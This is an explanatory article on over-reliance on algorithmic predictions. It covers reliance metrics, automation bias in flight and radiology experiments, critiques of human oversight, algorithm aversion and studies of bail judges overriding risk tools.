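# Over-reliance on algorithmic predictions and the supervision of deployed models

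## What relying too much on a prediction means

Over-reliance on algorithmic predictions means following a model's output when the output is wrong. The problem arises wherever a person makes the final decision after seeing a model's output, as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a judge opens a file with a risk score in it. Psychologists, statisticians, doctors and computer scientists have studied the problem and disagree about how often it happens and what would reduce it. A related problem is that a model that was accurate when an organisation introduced it can get worse over the following months, and the people who use it daily may not notice.

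A child-abuse hotline gives an example of both. The call workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a risk-assessment tool gives them a score for each call. A technical glitch made the tool show the wrong score for some calls, and the workers were less likely to follow the tool on those calls. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the glitch miscalculated inputs about earlier child-welfare history, but the workers had access to the correct records and could disregard a score that didn't fit them. Disregarding a wrong score can prevent a mistake on that call, but it doesn't fix the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that the workers might have detected the glitch itself if they had been given more information.

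### The basic terms

A prediction is any model output that estimates something unknown, whether or not it lies in the future. Risk scores, diagnoses, classifications and a chatbot's answers to questions all count. A model is deployed when an organisation starts using it on real cases. A human check is a person's review of a single output before it takes effect, which is what the hotline workers did with each call. Supervision is the organised, continuing work of finding out whether a deployed model still functions as intended, and of acting if it does not. Finding the glitch would have been part of this work. Monitoring is the part of supervision that involves measurement. Supervision depends on records of many cases, unlike a human check, but people often confuse the two because both involve a person working with a model.

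A human check can also fail badly. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes a case in which Jacksonville investigators ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed him at work when the suspect was selling a stolen car. Police arrested him anyway, and he spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but the only other step that Reason could identify was a photo lineup. A lineup is weak confirmation of a match because the software is designed to find faces that resemble the culprit's, so a witness may well pick the same wrong person, as the American Civil Liberties Union argued in a lawsuit over a similar arrest.

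If a model is well calibrated, its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so of 100 people flagged at 85 percent, about 85 turn out to be the right person. A similarity score of 85 percent need not mean this, and an officer who reads it as a probability may be badly misled. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. Researchers often report it as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model makes the probabilities far too low but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Either property can also worsen through drift, a change over time in a model's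 inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Four outcomes, and why agreement is a poor guide

When a person checks an output, the output is right or wrong and the person follows it or overrides it.

| | Person follows the output | Person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct decision | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

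*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a literature review for Microsoft, uses the word in much the same way, to mean that users accept incorrect outputs. The Jacksonville arrest belongs in the lower left cell, and the hotline workers' better moments belong in the lower right.

Over-reliance can't be measured by counting how often people agree with the model. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a perfect reader will agree with it 95 times and a reader who approves everything without looking will agree 100 times, a difference of only five cases. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give an example in which the agreement rate is even less informative. A model makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person follows seven, for an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven right ones, every final decision is correct.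 If the person follows all three wrong ones and only four right ones, 40% of the decisions are correct.

A person may also agree with the model by coincidence, because they might have given the same answer without it. For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the model when their own judgement differs from it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) similarly defines the "switch fraction" as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight used agreement fractions and eight used switch fractions. They point out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

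Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, whereas reliance is what people do with the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Time pressure can also lead people to follow advice they do not trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. A trust questionnaire provides some evidence of behaviour, though not very strong evidence.

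A serious objection to the four-outcome table is that its results depend on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure, but in the rare case that the AI is wrong, the table counts this as over-reliance. Similarly, if two loan applicants have identical files and only one later defaults, following the same advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. *In Search of Verifiability* therefore prefers a "strategy-graded" standard, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it is expected to do better than they would.

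The objection is right about blame. But the strategy-graded standard requires an estimate of how well the person and the model would each do on similar cases, which is often unavailable. The table requires only the outcome. It works well enough as a count of errors, as long as nobody assumes that the people counted in the lower left cell behaved badly.

### Comparing the first answer with the final one

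Schemmer and colleagues get round the coincidence problem by recording what people think before they see any advice. A participant answers, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Two measures come out of this:

- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

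Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, which makes blind deference easy to detect.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Among participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance only 29.6%. These participants mostly kept their first answer, and their bigger error was relying on the AI too little. The percentages are not reliable estimates for real workplaces, because the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong and did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

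The measures used by Schemmer and colleagues also leave out cases where the person and the model make the same mistake at the outset, since nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. The older convention, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their 22 experiments, counts such a case as over-reliance if the person keeps the wrong answer. So two studies can report different amounts of over-reliance from the same behaviour. The measures also need an independent first answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs none exists because the model's output is on the screen from the start. Asking for one may change behaviour, because people can anchor on what they have just written down.

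### When a human check beats the model alone

One can work out what a check must achieve without knowing anyone's first answer. Take a task with two possible answers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on its own, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right outputs that the person wrongly overturns. As a fraction of all cases, *a*(1 − *w*) were right and stay right, and (1 − *a*)*c* were wrong and become right. Accuracy after the check is the sum of these:

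*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is greater than *a* only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*

The person's correct overrides must outnumber their wrong ones, a condition Schoeffer and colleagues also reach.

The condition gets harder to meet as the model gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to wrongly overturn. *c* must exceed 9*w* at 90% accuracy and 99*w* at 99%. Since *c* cannot be more than 1, a person who wrongly overturns 1 in 90 of the right outputs of a 99% accurate model will make things worse even if they catch every error. If a person cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, *c* equals *w*, and their overrides will on average lower the accuracy of any model that is better than chance.

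Consider two readers who each check 1,000 outputs from a model that is 90% accurate.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs wrongly overturned | 18 of 900 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Wrong outputs followed | 60 | 40 |
| Outputs followed in total | 942 | 850 |
| Correct final decisions | 922 (92.2%) | 870 (87%) |

Reader B over-relies less than Reader A, following 40 wrong outputs where A follows 60. But B's decisions are worse than A's, and worse than the model's would have been with nobody checking. An employer who looked only at over-reliance would wrongly promote B over A.

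Guo and colleagues split this kind of shortfall into two parts. One comes from following the model too often or too seldom, and the other, which they call "discrimination loss" (unrelated to the AUC), comes from following it on the wrong cases. Their benchmark is a rational decision-maker with the same information, who would also make mistakes, but a perfect reader is a simpler benchmark for this example. B overrides 150 outputs. Only 100 outputs are wrong, so at least 50 of those overrides must replace a correct output with a wrong decision, and the best possible result with 150 overrides is 950 correct decisions. So 50 of B's 130 errors come from overriding too much, and the other 80 come from choosing the wrong outputs to override. Telling B to override less would help somewhat, but most of the loss would remain unless B also got better at spotting which outputs are wrong.

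This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often false. Suppose each of the model's errors is a missed cancer and each wrong override is only a needless scan. B catches 20 more cancers than A but orders 72 more needless scans, so B is the better reader if missing one cancer is worse than ordering 3.6 needless scans.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people overrode 40% of the wrong outputs of a model with 90% accuracy, they would lower overall accuracy by overturning more than 4.4% of its right outputs. At 99% accuracy, the limit would be 0.4%. Participants exceeded such a limit in one condition of an experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed. The AI was right about 67% of the time.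 Participants' correct overrides made up 4.1% of all decisions and their wrong overrides 10.0%, which reduced final accuracy to 61.5%.

Small studies can mislead in the other direction. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model gets seven of ten cases right, a person who follows seven of its outputs chosen at random and overrides the other three has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the model.

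### Two standards of success

The condition above compares a person using the model with the model alone. That is the right comparison if the organisation could let the model decide and wants to know whether a human check is worth paying for. Often it could not, because the law or professional rules require a human decision. The standard is then lower, and the person with the model should do no worse than the person without it. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, a model 90%, and the doctor using the model 86%, the model has improved the doctor's decisions, but they are still less accurate than the model's own. Much of the disagreement over whether human checks "work" comes from people using different comparisons.

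Schemmer and colleagues ask for more than either standard and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for teams that outperform both the person and the AI. Their own participants did not meet that standard. Those who saw no explanations were 55.5% accurate before the AI's advice and 53.9% accurate after it, while the AI was 50% accurate on the chosen reviews. The drop after advice was not statistically significant.

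Four views on the remedy differ mainly over which of these quantities needs attention. Sceptics about human checks think people defer to predictions they should question, so *c* stays low and a reviewer's signature offers less protection than it seems to. Those who want fewer human overrides worry more about *w*, because every right output that a confident professional overturns is a loss, and the losses mount as models improve. Those who favour better design think both numbers depend heavily on how and when a system presents its output, and that a good interface can raise *c* without raising *w*. Advocates of organised monitoring focus on *a*, which can fall after deployment with little chance that any one reader will notice, because each sees only one case at a time.

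## The view that people defer to predictions they should question

Sceptics about human checks think an organisation cannot assume that people will catch a model's errors just because they have the authority to overrule it. They argue that people correct some wrong outputs, but that the number is too low and varies too much between settings for a human check to count as a safeguard before anyone has tested it. The view began in research on industrial plants and aircraft, long before most of today's predictive models existed.

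Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic version of this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about process plants, where an automatic system controls production and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable but still leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is to monitor the automatic system, which the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. A computer can consider more factors than a person and decide faster, so the operator can't follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator's sense of what is acceptable is a poor test, and Bainbridge called the monitoring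 an "impossible task" for this reason.

Bainbridge's argument applies well to a nurse who has to check a risk score that a model computed from dozens of variables. It is weaker when the person has information that the model lacks. The child-abuse hotline workers, for instance, had the correct records, so they didn't need to be better than the tool at weighing evidence. The argument is strongest when the person and the model have the same information and the model weighs it better.

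In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which they said can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions, and "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would have helped. They also warned that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict how people will use an automated system. If so, an employer who sees one reviewer work carefully can infer little about how the next will work.

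### An experiment with simulated flights

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people work with an imperfect aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

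The aid missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told the students using it that it could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student could therefore check any instruction by looking at another part of the screen.

Skitka counted two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid doesn't flag it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

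| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses where the aid was right (of 88) | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nine of the 39 students in the analysis of commission errors followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. Aviation Today's trade article *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

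However, the students with the aid scored better overall, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. It gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and lost them about 6 on the other 12. The aid would therefore do more harm than good only if a mistake on one of the 12 were at least 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the 88, which is quite possible in a real cockpit. The figures also slightly overstate how well the unaided students did, since Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it.

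The students did better with the aid than without it, but only slightly better than the aid would have done alone. If the simulator had carried out the aid's instructions automatically, it would have got 88 events right. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's mistakes but lost about 5 of its correct responses, some probably through slips rather than deliberate overrides, so the net gain was less than one event in 100.

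They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. As undergraduates flying for course credit, they may have had less reason to be careful than a pilot with passengers, but Skitka reports that automation bias was still a problem in a companion study of two-person crews of pilots.

### Why a check can fail

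People tend to pay less attention to a system that is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Skitka's students had competing tasks because the joystick task ran continuously, and people working in a busy clinic have many too. But a heavier workload doesn't always mean more deference. Bainbridge quotes an older observation that operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy. So giving reviewers fewer cases may not be enough to make them check properly.

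Even a person who keeps looking will find rare errors hard to spot. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy out figures without taking them in. She also thought designers shouldn't add artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would then stop trusting the system. A reviewer who sees 20 outputs a day from a model with 99% accuracy will meet about one wrong output in a working week. The half-hour limit probably doesn't apply directly to reviewing files, though, because each file calls for a decision, which may hold attention better than watching a display.

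Checking also takes effort and seldom brings a benefit. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Most employers introduce a model partly to save time, and a reviewer who redoes the model's work on every case uses up the time saved. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, as saying that the people who review banned Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases. A manager can easily see that a careful reviewer is slow, but may never learn of the mistakes the reviewer prevented.

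A confident or fluent output can look more accurate than it is. A colleague who is unsure often hesitates or qualifies what they say, which warns the listener to be careful. But a language model can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and a risk score looks just as precise when the record behind it contains an error. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in process plants, where automatic control can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is out of control. She recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously", which few predictive models do.

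Knowing about the danger may not be enough to protect people from it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. This is only weak evidence about fluency, since the physicians may have followed the advice for other reasons.

Agreement between a person and a model can also mislead, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each decide whether a scan shows a tumour, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on 64% of scans and both wrong on 4%. They are then right 94% of the time when they agree (64 out of 68), so agreement is a good reason for confidence. But they look at the same scan, and a blurred area may cause both to make a mistake. If they are both wrong on 12% of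 scans, they are both right on 72%, and they are right only 86% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, which is no better than either alone.

A doctor who treats the model as an independent second opinion will therefore be too confident when its prediction matches their own judgment, and less likely to order another test. The problem gets worse if the doctor sees the prediction first, because their judgment may then be partly based on it. The photo lineup in the Jacksonville case had the same weakness.

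Finally, people who work with a model may feel that they share responsibility with it. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been excusing mistakes that had other causes.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help either. In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared students who flew alone with pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to work through, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a colleague with nothing else to do would have helped, though most second reviewers have other work too.

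Skitka tried some simple remedies in the same experiment. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction. Explaining omission and commission errors to students beforehand reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students with this training still followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average (43%), compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training.

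### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong advice can also mislead professionals. In their study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience gave some protection, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Experience may not protect people in every field, since Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

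The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones. It does not measure how well they would have done with no suggestion. If they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong suggestions lowered it by about 30. The overall effect of such a tool would depend on how often it was wrong. If one suggestion in ten were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, they would be right about 74% of the time.

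The AI in the experiment was also simulated, so the researchers controlled which of its suggestions were wrong. A real model's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones they chose. No patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Radiologists also rate mammograms on a scale with several categories, so a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer.

Sánchez classifies findings from simulated reading experiments as "signals", which suggest hypotheses but don't establish how large an effect is in practice. Sánchez's review also includes a large randomised trial in Sweden, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. Radiologists can evidently benefit from an AI system overall while doing badly on the cases where it is wrong. The sceptics' view is compatible with both results if they claim only that radiologists are poor at catching the system's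 errors, not that they would be better off without it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) turns these doubts about reviewers into an argument about government policy. It has five steps:

1. Many policies allow a public body to use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them.
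3. The policies therefore don't protect the public from the algorithm's mistakes.
4. The policies do make the algorithm look safe, so public bodies can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with what is wrong with them.
5. When the algorithm does harm, the vendor and the public body can point to the human overseer and escape accountability.

Green cites the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a score from a commercial risk-assessment tool. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores in 2016, partly because it expected them to use their own discretion. If Green is right about the second step, the court was too confident that they would. Green also discusses a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a facial recognition match. The Jacksonville arrest fits the fifth step, since the sheriff's office could play down the software's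 match only because people had acted between the match and the arrest.

The fourth step is harder to support with experiments than the second, because it depends on what public bodies would do if nobody offered them human oversight as a solution. Some might drop a bad algorithm or fix it. Others might use it without any check, and a poor check could be better than none for the people affected. Even Skitka's students corrected nearly half of the aid's mistakes.

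Green wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed human oversight works, rather than to remove the human reviewer. The public would then review the justification, and the body could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. At present, critics have to show that a human check fails, often after the damage is done. Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the public body, which would have to show in advance that the check works. Outside government, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, similarly warn that automation bias can leave a user without meaningful control of an AI system.

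The overseer in Green's fifth step is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. An employer may choose the model, decide what appears on the screen and allow three minutes per case, and then hold the reviewer responsible for the error that got through. The reviewer may have felt only partly responsible when approving the output, but afterwards everybody treats the decision as the reviewer's alone.

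Elish's point doesn't excuse every reviewer. The Jacksonville investigators could have found out that Richardson had been at work, and the software didn't stop them from looking. The point applies best to reviewers who lacked the time, information or authority to do anything else. An inquiry into a failed check should find out which of these the reviewer had before deciding how much to blame them.

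### Deference can be reasonable

A natural objection to the sceptics is that deferring to a good model is often sensible. Checking has a cost, and a person who checks everything may be wasting time that they could spend on harder cases. Let *e* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent and *k* the cost of the check. Leaving aside any right outputs that the person wrongly overturns, a check is worth making only if

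*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and a five-minute check catches half of its errors. A reviewer will need 200 checks, or nearly 17 hours of work, to catch one error on average. That is far too long to spend finding one email that a spam filter has misfiled, but very little compared with the 86 days that Richardson spent in custody. Some of what researchers count as over-reliance is therefore probably a sensible decision not to spend time checking.

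Sceptics can accept this objection and keep most of their view. If reviewers have good reasons not to check the output, they may not be careless, but the objection gives no reason to believe that the check works. If they aren't checking, the organisation shouldn't tell patients or defendants that a person has examined the output.

The reviewer who spends time checking a prediction is also usually not the person harmed if it is wrong. A check might take five minutes from a reviewer with a long queue, while a missed error could lead to someone else's arrest or missed diagnosis. Skipping the check can therefore be reasonable for the reviewer but a bad decision once the effects on everyone are considered. An employer can partly correct this by allowing more time for cases where an error would be serious.

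It is also doubtful that Skitka's students were making a sensible trade. They could check an instruction with a glance at the gauges, so *k* was small. If they had been saving effort for the joystick task, the group with the aid would probably have done better at it, but Skitka found no significant difference between the groups. The students with the aid also didn't find the work easier or report putting in less effort. They may have been saving attention in some way these measures didn't capture, but there is no direct evidence of it.

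To defer sensibly, a reviewer also needs a reasonable estimate of *e* for the case at hand. A model that is wrong on 1% of all cases may be wrong on 10% of some unusual group, and a reviewer who knows only the average will check that group too little. In the example above, the time needed to catch one error would fall from nearly 17 hours to about 100 minutes in the unusual group. The estimate can also go out of date. A reviewer who stopped checking because the model was accurate at launch will have few chances to notice if it later gets worse, and may have lost some of the skill needed to tell.

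## The view that people overrule predictions they should follow

Other researchers think rejecting a correct prediction is the more harmful mistake, since overrides lower a good model's accuracy unless people can tell which outputs are wrong. Wrong overrides also attract less attention than the sceptics' examples. A man arrested because of a false software match may be able to prove that he was elsewhere, but if a judge jails a defendant before trial whom a risk score rated low-risk, nobody finds out whether he would have come to court.

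The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for this view in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgements with predictions from a formula or table, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. He found almost none in which the experts clearly did better. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula doesn't have to be a good one, because adding up the relevant facts with equal weights often beat expert judgement. One reason is that a formula always gives the same prediction from the same facts, whereas an expert's judgement may depend on the previous case or the time of day.

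Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But most reasons for making an exception are much weaker than a broken leg. Suppose the professor merely looks tired, and he looks tired twice as often on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. The chance that he will go falls from 90% to about 82%, so the best prediction is still that he will go. To justify an override, tiredness would have to be more than nine times as common on the evenings he stays at home, or more than 99 times as common if the formula gave a 99% chance.

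Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula do so too often, and are wrong more often than right when they do. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express Meehl's ideas as statements about probability. They use "Meehl's postulate" for the assumption that the model is better than the person both at detecting a condition and at ruling it out. Their "broken leg" assumption is only that the person is sometimes right when the model is wrong. Both assumptions can be true, so a doctor may correctly remember several patients whom the model got wrong and still do harm by overruling it as often as she does.

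### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave a psychological explanation for these overrides in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people and a statistical model used the same information to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

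Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise the estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants believed it came from an algorithm and others believed it came from people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved their estimates further towards it.

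The experiments differ in ways that could explain the results.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the algorithm | Some participants saw it make mistakes | Participants did not see how accurate it was |
| The decision | Choose one set of forecasts | Move any distance towards the advice |
| The alternative | A human's forecasts, usually the participant's own | The same advice with a human label |

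People may therefore start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. Another possibility is that they trust an algorithm more than a stranger but trust their own judgment more than either. Logg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

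Algorithm appreciation doesn't rule out under-reliance. Suppose a participant first guesses 160 pounds and is then advised that the answer is 180. She would move to 166 if the advice came from a person and to 168 if it came from an algorithm. She gives the person's advice 30% weight and the algorithm's 40%, so she shows algorithm appreciation. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, the best weight might be 80%, in which case she still relies on it far too little.

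### Bail judges

Laboratory forecasts have low stakes and clear answers, so evidence from professionals matters more. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. For each defendant, a judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

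Nobody can count how many of these overrides turned out badly, because a detained defendant can't miss court or commit a crime outside. Economists call this the selective labels problem, in which judges' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A judge might also depart from the recommendations simply because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did, which would be a difference in values rather than a failure of prediction.

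Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by holding the release rate constant. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but preferred more releases would have the same misconduct rate as the tool, and only a judge who ranked defendants differently could do better or worse.

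To find the tool's rate, the researchers needed to know how defendants whom some judges had detained would have behaved if released. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so judges on the same shift faced similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly all the defendants below some risk score, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for everyone below that score, including people whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a line and extended it to 100% release. They repeated this for a range of scores.

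By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have at the same release rate. On average, their discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. By a rough calculation, the detained defendants would then have had a rate of only about 9%, which would mean that the judges detained people who were on average safer than those they released. The 9% is imprecise, because changing the 14.7% by one percentage point, its standard error, changes the 9% by about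 six points. Releasing everyone would have increased total misconduct from about 13.2 to 14.7 defendants per 100, even though the rate among those released would have fallen.

The method depends heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool. The method depends less on extending the line. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

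The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it at least as often as their colleagues and used the information in the scores in much the same way. The difference seems to come from how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Dawes's argument would lead us to expect this kind of inconsistency.

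Angelova and colleagues describe similar findings from other professions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation ended up with worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that when doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences between patients usually didn't justify the departure. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, which is harder to fit into the pattern. One possible explanation is that doctors know when a guideline doesn't apply.

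### Radiologists who underweight the AI

Unlike the bail judges, radiologists can gain little from an accurate model even when they pay attention to it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Although the AI used only the X-ray, it discriminated better than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85.

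The selective labels problem arises here too, because doctors mostly order further tests when a radiologist has already seen something suspicious. Many chest conditions also have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the history. A condition counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. This gave every case a label, whether or not a hospital would have followed it up.

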